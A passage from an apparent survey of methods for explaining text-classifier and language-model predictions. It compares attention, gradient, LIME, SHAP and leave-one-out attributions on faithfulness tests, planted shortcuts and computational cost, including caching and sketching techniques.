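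This calculation deletes the unselected words. ICE's second method, infill, replaces them with words from other documents, excluding words that obviously indicate a label. The example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores only 0.61. Retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation is the same.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using up to 500 examples of each. Each explanation was the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by gradient or by attention averaged over all layers and heads. The table gives the win rates under deletion, first for attention and then for gradients.

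| Model | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (film reviews) | e-SNLI (inference) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6, 56.0 | 44.0, 42.6 | 64.0, 29.5 | 70.8, 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4, 41.8 | 50.3, 54.0 | 66.6, 45.3 | 57.0, 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2, 42.4 | 71.3, 68.6 | 86.4, 83.7 | 56.0, 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2, 46.0 | 52.5, 47.4 | 85.2, 97.2 | 47.5, 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4, 55.4 | 94.9, 91.4 | 77.3, 53.9 | 62.2, 55.1 |
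| Mistral | 57.5, 47.4 | 83.8, 78.4 | 71.1, 50.7 | 51.7, 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2, 40.5 | 84.6, 70.2 | 63.7, 55.2 | 49.4, 39.1 |

Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons. Explanations did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 settings, 14 of them with gradients and four with attention. Gradients often gave the highest rank to a function word at the start of the sentence. For the "gorgeous" review, the gradient explanation of Llama 3.1 selected "a" and did worse than every random set of words.

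Some of the 18 failures are weaker evidence than others. Seven of the win rates are within four points of 50%, which is roughly the margin of error that Basu and Chakraborty report for similar results. Four of the 18 settings, one of them also close to 50%, use GPT-2, which may classify too poorly for the test to mean much. In a separate prompting experiment, GPT-2 with the standard prompt labelled only 52% of SST-2 sentences and 31% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Rewording the SST-2 prompt lowered attention's win rate from 72.7% to 43.4%, which put it behind gradients.

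The random baseline strongly affects the verdict. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to steps of a model's written reasoning instead of words, ICE and ordinary comprehensiveness disagreed in 53 settings. In 49 of these, comprehensiveness was high but the explanation did not clearly beat random steps. Removing almost any part of the reasoning damaged the answer, so a large drop in confidence was weak evidence of which steps mattered.

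### The effect of replacing words instead of deleting them

The largest change between deletion and infill was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention's win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill, while the win rate for gradients stayed almost the same (83.7% and 83.4%). Attention therefore did slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under infill.

Most changes were smaller. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of at least 55% as positive evidence, and switching to infill moved attention's win rate across that threshold in five of 28 settings. On IMDB, infill usually raised the win rate, for example from 52.5% to 75.3% for Llama 3.1. They suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while infill keeps its length. But infill is also biased, because the borrowed words can still carry evidence for a label. Basu and Chakraborty recommend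 reporting both tests and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they did for Qwen's attention on e-SNLI (77.3% and 77.5%).

There was no detectable correlation between the win rates and agreement with human rationales. That result comes from three of the models on e-SNLI. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so a small one could have gone unnoticed.

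The main ICE experiment includes no wrapper method, but a smaller experiment with BERT includes one, LIME. The table gives sufficiency scores, where higher is better.

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.398 | 0.394 |
| e-SNLI | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| IMDB | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| BoolQ | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
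| MultiRC | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.079 |

LIME was best on the two datasets with short texts, and attention or gradients were best on the three with long texts. Individual explanations were significantly better than random in only three settings: 57.4% of them with gradients on IMDB, 33.2% with attention on IMDB, and 11.4% with LIME on SST-2. The zeros in the other settings are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because with 100 random sets per document, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After correction for testing many documents, the test cannot report any rate between zero and about 10%.

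### Holding the retained information equal

Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score instead of using a fixed cut-off, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan found that the amount of text kept can affect the result more than the quality of the explanation does. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores had a better sufficiency result than every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

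Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose one method gives the words of Review A, "superb cast great film", scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.81 and 0.25. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2.8 words on average and the second 2.12. After the correction, the two methods have the same scores at any target share, so neither gains an advantage from its scale.

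Huang and Chan repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and averaged the results over five datasets, two of which are for text generation, not classification. On the sufficiency version, all eight methods beat random scores for both Llama and Mistral, but seven of them scored within 0.02 of each other on each model. On the comprehensiveness version, random scores beat attention and two erasure methods on one model, and two gradient methods on the other. The order of the families therefore reversed between two models of similar size.

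The methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained, which is far longer than a useful rationale. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. The test also sets the vectors of dropped words to zero, so the concern about unfamiliar inputs still applies.

Which method scores best can also depend on the measure. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews using four measures of faithfulness. Gradient saliency was best on the two measures that keep words at random, LIME on the third and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, on the fourth. The paper's text calls DeepLIFT the most faithful overall, especially on the two random measures, but its table shows saliency ahead on both. Saliency also had some of the most evenly spread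 scores, so its lead in comprehensiveness may partly reflect the bias that Huang and Chan identified.

### When methods agree with each other

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether similar scores from several methods are a sign that the methods are right, though with features inside a language model instead of words. They obtained 32,768 features from GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal state into many features meant to be individually recognisable. They then trained a small network to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from 116 of these features, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input × gradient.

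Xie and Al-Moubayed measured each feature's effect by increasing it inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods significantly predicted whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

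Part of this gap may arise because the scores explain the small network, while the measured effects are in GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently. The result still shows that agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness, at least for this model and task. Methods that share an assumption, such as a baseline for missing information, can also share the errors it causes.

In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

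### An earlier ranking that favoured gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared wrappers and gradient filters on three tasks and three types of network in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. To test faithfulness, they masked words in order of importance, a tenth of the text at a time, and tracked the classifier's F1 score. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the score fell earlier, which indicates a more faithful explanation. The table shows their results for BERT.

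| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Gradient, by length | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Input × gradient, by average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Input × gradient, by length | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |

The methods in the last two rows both use input × gradient, which produces several hundred numbers for each word. They differ only in whether they average these numbers or take the length of the vector they form. On e-SNLI, averaging came last and vector length came first, even though the average has the clearer theoretical meaning because it ranks words in the same order as the dot product that approximates leave-one-out. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between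 words. On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens, no method was clearly better than random scores.

The study's overall ranking put gradients summarised by their length first, then LIME, with estimated Shapley values and leave-one-out last. This ranking averages faithfulness with four other properties, including agreement with human rationales, so it partly measures plausibility. Shapley values, LIME and leave-one-out were best at indicating how confident the classifier was, as expected, since they directly measure changes in its confidence.

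### The circularity of deletion tests

Zhou and Shah obtained nearly the opposite ranking for another BERT-type model on film-review sentences. Their own search method scored highest on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, at 0.720, followed by LIME and SHAP. Integrated gradients scored 0.481. Gradient length, which did well for Atanasova and colleagues, scored only 0.218, the lowest apart from random scores.

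The leading methods probably score well because they work much as the test does. LIME, SHAP and the search choose words by running the model on texts with words missing, which is also how comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of the choice. Gradient length uses only the complete text and ignores whether a word counted for or against the prediction. The parallel local search of Hase and colleagues has an even more direct advantage, since it optimises the test score itself.

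Leave-one-out on Review A is an extreme case. Its four zeros miss both words that matter, but they would count as error-free under a measure that compares each word's score with the effect of deleting that word. Zhou and Shah argue more generally that any explanation method can be ranked first by some measure, such as closeness to that method's own output. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by how useful they are for a practical task.

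However, methods that delete words do not always score well on tests that do the same. Leave-one-out did badly in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test. It set one word vector at a time to zero, while the test masked at least a tenth of the text at once. A method benefits most when it removes words in the same way and in the same numbers as the test. ICE compares explanations with random words, which shows whether a method beats chance but does not correct for this advantage, because the random words are not chosen by a search.

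### Planted shortcuts

One way to avoid this circularity is to train a classifier to use particular words, so that the right explanation is known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this to help developers find shortcuts, rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. BERT models trained on IMDB, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Existing methods gave conflicting results. In one sentence, "eastwood" scored highest of any word by gradient length but lowest by LIME and by input × gradient.

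Their test works as follows:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Copy some training examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Add these copies to the original data, making it 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier is right on nearly all new examples with planted tokens, and that the second is right only half the time.
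5. Apply each explanation method to the first classifier, and count how many of its top words are planted tokens.

The planted tokens determine the label by one of three rules. In the first, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens among the top-ranked words, averaged over two sentiment datasets and one toxic-comment dataset. Each cell lists the results for the three rules in that order. Where a method had several settings, the table uses one of its stronger ones.

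| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 99, 95, 99 | 77, 51, 53 |
| Input × gradient | 43, 45, 43 | 100, 60, 87 |
| Integrated gradients | 80, 57, 60 | 100, 76, 76 |
| LIME | 99, 75, 75 | 100, 78, 77 |

For BERT, gradient length was clearly best, followed by LIME, integrated gradients and input × gradient. For the LSTM, gradient length was worst and the other three were fairly close, with LIME slightly ahead on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged. LIME, the only wrapper, was the most consistent across the two networks, but it needed at least 1,000 altered copies of each text to do this well.

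The results come from one training run per classifier, but the gaps between methods are large. Gradient length's good result on BERT also fits the ranking by Atanasova and colleagues, who used a different kind of test. The BERT result conflicts with Zhou and Shah's deletion scores, which is further evidence that those scores depend on how a method works as well as on how faithful it is.

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) built another test with known answers by joining sentences from different classes into a mosaic. They checked whether each method, when explaining a label, gave credit to the sentences of that class. Integrated gradients was the best of six methods across three classification tasks. The test assumes that the classifier finds its evidence for a label in the sentences that people gave that label. This is often reasonable, but the researchers did not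 plant the evidence to guarantee it.

### What planted answers leave open

Planting a shortcut avoids two problems with deletion tests. The test compares the selected words with the planted ones, so a method gains no advantage from resembling the measure. It also does not depend on how the classifier responds to a text with most of its words missing, although methods such as LIME still use altered texts to produce their explanations.

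The known answer covers only the planted tokens. Near-perfect accuracy shows that the first classifier uses them, and the second classifier's failure shows that the other words do not predict the planted label. Neither check proves that the first classifier ignores the rest of the review. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tried examples in which the planted token contradicted the original label, so a classifier had to override the evidence from the other words to follow the rule. The explanation methods scored much the same on these examples.

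Success on simple shortcuts may not carry over to ordinary decisions. Input × gradient found the single planted token in every IMDB review with the LSTM, but only 35% of the planted tokens when the rule required two together. In most film reviews, the evidence is spread over many more words, none of which determines the label with certainty. Because planted tests add a cue to the text, they also do not show whether a method can explain a prediction that depends on something being absent. Adding a cue was the easier case in the experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed.

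Developers also usually do not know which shortcuts their classifier has learned. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for them in real training data by examining documents where a suspected cue points to the wrong label. Suppose a classifier mistakes 15% of the negative reviews that mention an award for positive ones, but only 5% of the other negative reviews. If a statistical test finds that the difference is too large to be chance, a second stage tests the cue on edited versions of the documents. This is necessary because reviews that mention awards may also contain more praise, and the classifier could be responding to that instead.

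## What does each family cost to run?

No family gives the most faithful explanations in every test, so the choice between them often depends on how much computation they need and how much access the user has to the model. The usual unit of computation is the model call, one run of the classifier on one input. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 280 words, according to Treviso and Martins. The table shows the number of calls needed to explain the classification of one review of that length, not counting the call that made the prediction.

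| Method | Family | Extra model calls for 280 words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attention | Filter | None | Internals |
| Gradient, input × gradient | Filter | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Internals |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | Filter | 20 to 300 forward passes and as many backward | Internals |
| Leave-one-out | Wrapper | 280 | Outputs only |
| Forward selection of ten words | Wrapper | 2,755 | Outputs only |
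| LIME, default settings | Wrapper | 5,000 | Outputs only |
| Full backward elimination | Wrapper | Up to 39,340 | Outputs only |
| Exhaustive search | Wrapper | 2²⁸⁰ | Outputs only |
| Sparse attention, rationalizers | Embedded | None | Control of training |

To choose ten words from a 280-word text, forward selection scores 280 single words, then 279 pairs, and so on down to 271 sets of ten, for a total of 2,755 sets. Backward elimination scores 39,340 sets only if it continues until no words are left. An exhaustive search would score all 2²⁸⁰ subsets, a number with 85 digits. Hase and colleagues could search exhaustively only on texts of about ten tokens, since ten tokens have 1,024 subsets.

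### Why call counts can mislead

Calls on short texts take less compute than calls on long ones. If the method deletes the unselected words, forward selection of ten words processes about 15,000 words in total. Leave-one-out makes a tenth as many calls but processes about 78,000 words, because each call includes almost the whole review. Backward elimination processes up to 7.3 million words. Masking the words instead of deleting them removes forward selection's advantage, because every input is then full length.

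Some methods can also run their calls in parallel. The 280 shortened reviews in leave-one-out do not depend on each other, so a computer with enough memory can process them together. Backward elimination needs up to 280 rounds in sequence, because the results of each round determine which word to drop before the next.

Treviso and Martins's erasure method needs one call for each selected word, or ten for an IMDB review, while attention needs no extra calls. In their timings, training the simple reader model on erasure explanations took about two minutes per pass through the IMDB data, compared with one minute for attention. On Yelp, it took four hours instead of three.

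### What closed models rule out

Customers of commercial language models usually send text to the provider and get text back. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, as Rauba and colleagues point out, and so does reading its attention weights. These customers therefore can't use any filter in the table, nor can they use sparse attention or rationalizers, because they can't change the network's design.

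Wrappers remain possible, but most need the probability of the predicted label, which some services don't provide. In the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its output tokens. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that these models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when the developer also required a fixed answer format.

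If the service returns only a label, leave-one-out loses most of its information. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.60. The most likely label is still "positive", so the word appears to have no effect. One can estimate the probability by asking for many answers and counting the labels, but with 100 answers per text, leave-one-out on our review would take 28,100 calls, and each estimate can still have a standard error of up to five percentage points. The test that Rauba and colleagues designed for random outputs takes a similar number of calls, because it samples several answers for every replacement word at every position.

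Another option is to measure how much the text of the answer changes. Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms, removed some of the symptoms, and used a separate small model to compare the new answer's meaning with the original's. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly adapts LIME by removing whole sentences and scoring how much the answer degrades. Neither approach needs probabilities, but a change in the answer's text is a cruder signal than a change in the model's confidence. Each call also costs more when the model reasons before answering.

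A third option is to take gradients from a different model. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tries to find which earlier information led an AI agent to a particular action. It runs small open-weight models on the record of what the agent saw and did, and never queries the agent's own model. Ranking the possible sources takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The full system, which combines several such rankings, identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model on the same task. So the small models' gradients carry useful information about the closed model.

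### The price of embedded methods

Embedded methods add computation earlier, during training, and sometimes reduce accuracy. The table compares the classifiers that Treviso and Martins trained. All times are for a single graphics processor, and training could stop before the maximum number of epochs (passes through the training data).

| Classifier | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Yelp | Time per epoch, IMDB and Yelp | Maximum epochs, IMDB and Yelp |
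|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 91.79 | 75.80 | 2 minutes, 3 hours | 10, 5 |
| Sparsemax attention | 91.52 | 75.72 | 2 minutes, 3 hours | 10, 5 |
| HardKuma rationalizer | 91.06 | 74.36 | 2 minutes, 5 hours | 25, 10 |
| Bernoulli rationalizer | 86.99 | 70.12 | 2 minutes, 5 hours | 25, 10 |

Sparsemax is barely worse than softmax attention by these measures. It makes about 70 more mistakes on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, while HardKuma makes about 180 more and the Bernoulli version makes 1,200 more. The Bernoulli version was even less accurate than a linear bag-of-words classifier, which scored 88.96%. The rationalizers also have more than twice as many trainable parameters (1.1 million against 474,000), and training them on Yelp could take up to 50 hours, compared with 15 for the attention models.

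These are small recurrent networks, and the loss in accuracy varies by task. On news topics, HardKuma was slightly more accurate than softmax attention (96.38% against 96.28%).

The larger practical drawback of an embedded method is that its user must train, test and deploy a new classifier to replace the existing one. As with counterfactual training, the new classifier cannot be used to explain the old one's past decisions. Changing the target length of a rationalizer's selections usually requires retraining it.

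Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many explanations we need. Treviso and Martins trained on 22,500 IMDB reviews, so ten epochs take 225,000 forward and backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, this equals 675,000 forward passes, enough for leave-one-out to explain about 2,400 reviews. Retraining could soon save computation for a service that explains every decision, but not for an auditor with ten disputed decisions. It compares less well with filters, which need very little computation on the existing model if its internals are available.

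### Caching, grouping and proxy models

Much of the recent work on wrappers that use less compute deals with language models that answer questions from long documents. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) removes one sentence or paragraph at a time and measures the fall in the log-probability of the model's original answer. It speeds up this version of leave-one-out in three main ways.

The first is caching. In a language model that reads from left to right, the stored results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If we delete the 200th word of a review, the results for the first 199 words stay the same, so the model can reuse them. Over all deletions, this saves about half of the computation in theory, and the measured speedup was about 1.6 times. The scores do not change, apart from rounding errors. BERT cannot do this, because its results for each token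 also depend on the words that follow.

Grouping removes larger pieces first. The method scores whole paragraphs, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and then applies leave-one-out to the sentences in that shortened text. The same steps can be applied to sentences and then words. If our 280-word review has 14 sentences of 20 words each, scoring the sentences takes 14 calls and scoring each word in the best three takes 60 more, for a total of 74 instead of 280. The number of words read falls by a factor of about eleven, because most of these calls are on a 60-word text.

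Grouping assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several paragraphs. Redundant words, such as "superb" and "great" in Review A, break this assumption.

The third technique scores sentences with a smaller proxy from the same model family. The large model writes the answer, and the proxy calculates how likely that answer is with each sentence removed. On HotpotQA, the 70-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter proxy. These correlations may overstate how well the proxies rank sentences, because most sentences score near zero and a few large scores can dominate the result. A safer version uses the proxy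 only to discard unpromising sentences, then scores the rest with the large model. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter proxy ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large scores in the large model.

Combining these techniques sometimes made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The results were also closer to exact leave-one-out than attention weights or gradients were. This is good evidence that the shortcuts approximate leave-one-out well, but little evidence about whether leave-one-out is the right explanation.

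### Fewer altered copies

A sparse surrogate is meant to estimate the scores from a smaller number of texts, each with many pieces missing, instead of testing every word separately. ContextCite, a 2024 method that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used for comparison, runs the model on versions of the prompt with different sources removed and fits a linear model to the probability of the original answer. This is close to LIME with the lasso. If only a few sources matter and their effects roughly add up, the lasso can find them from far fewer runs than there are sources. The linear model may fit badly if the effects interact strongly, however many runs are used.

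Liu, Kandpal and Raffel matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measured accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, which favours their method, because ContextCite estimates effects across many combinations of missing sources rather than removing one source at a time.

Shapley values need even more model calls, since the exact calculation uses every subset. For ten symptoms, the method of Naudot and colleagues takes 10,240 calls if it reruns the model each time a subset comes up, and 1,024 if it stores the answers. Another version of their method needs fewer calls because it computes Shapley values within a small window that slides along the list, while everything outside the window stays in the prompt. With a three-word window, our review has 278 windows of eight subsets each, which takes 2,224 calls, or 1,116 if answers that occur in more than one window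 are stored.

The drawback is that the scores no longer have to add up, and two features with the same role can get different scores. In one example with four features, two interchangeable features scored ½ and ¼ because one appeared in more windows than the other.

### Sketching

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores together. It gives each token a setting w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and multiplies the token's contribution to attention by 1 − w in every layer. The model's output is then a smooth function of these settings, so a Taylor series can describe how the output changes as a token's w increases.

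The first term of the series is the gradient, which gives the usual shortcut to leave-one-out. Later terms correct for the fact that deletion is a large change. Computing them all is impractical, because the third-order terms for 280 words already include 280³, or about 22 million, coefficients. The algorithm therefore works with random summaries called sketches:

1. Compute the output and its exact gradient for the full text.
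2. Choose a random direction that changes all the settings at once, and compute how the gradient changes along it, up to a chosen order. This gives a noisy estimate of the later terms for every token.
3. Repeat with other random directions, discard the most extreme estimates, and average the rest.
4. Delete the tokens whose estimates seem least reliable one at a time, and run the model to get their exact scores.

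The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let Tᵣ be the table of all coefficients of order r, and let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The model is stable if

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the text. This means that the higher-order terms must shrink quickly. It also limits the total effect of the words, so a text can have a few influential words or many weak ones, but the number of strongly influential words cannot keep growing with its length.

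For a stable model, the algorithm estimates every score to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99, using at most a constant times

√log(1/ε) / ε

calls. The bound does not depend on the number of tokens. If the text has fewer tokens than this number of calls, the algorithm simply uses ordinary leave-one-out.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They consider functions for which finding the leave-one-out scores means finding the diagonal entries of an unknown matrix, and each call returns only the product of that matrix with chosen vectors. After too few calls, some of those entries are too uncertain to estimate accurately, so no algorithm that learns about the model only through such calls can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. A method that examines the network's structure directly might still do better.

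With the constants used in the proof, ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success require about 114,000 calls, so the method is not guaranteed to save any calls on a 280-word review. The constants may be much larger than necessary, but only experiments on long texts can show how many calls the method needs in practice.

In the small experiment run so far, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a heated coating turns. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They scored that passage exactly and used eight sketches to estimate the effects of removing the others, repeating the procedure 128 times. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability but does not establish it for higher orders or longer prompts. Their sketches also varied less than those of an earlier method with the same number of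 calls. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that ordinary leave-one-out may be faster for twelve passages.

Sketching also needs access to the model's weights, unlike an ordinary wrapper, because it computes gradients and changes the attention calculation in every layer. Customers of a closed model therefore cannot use it, although they pay for every call and would benefit most from making fewer.
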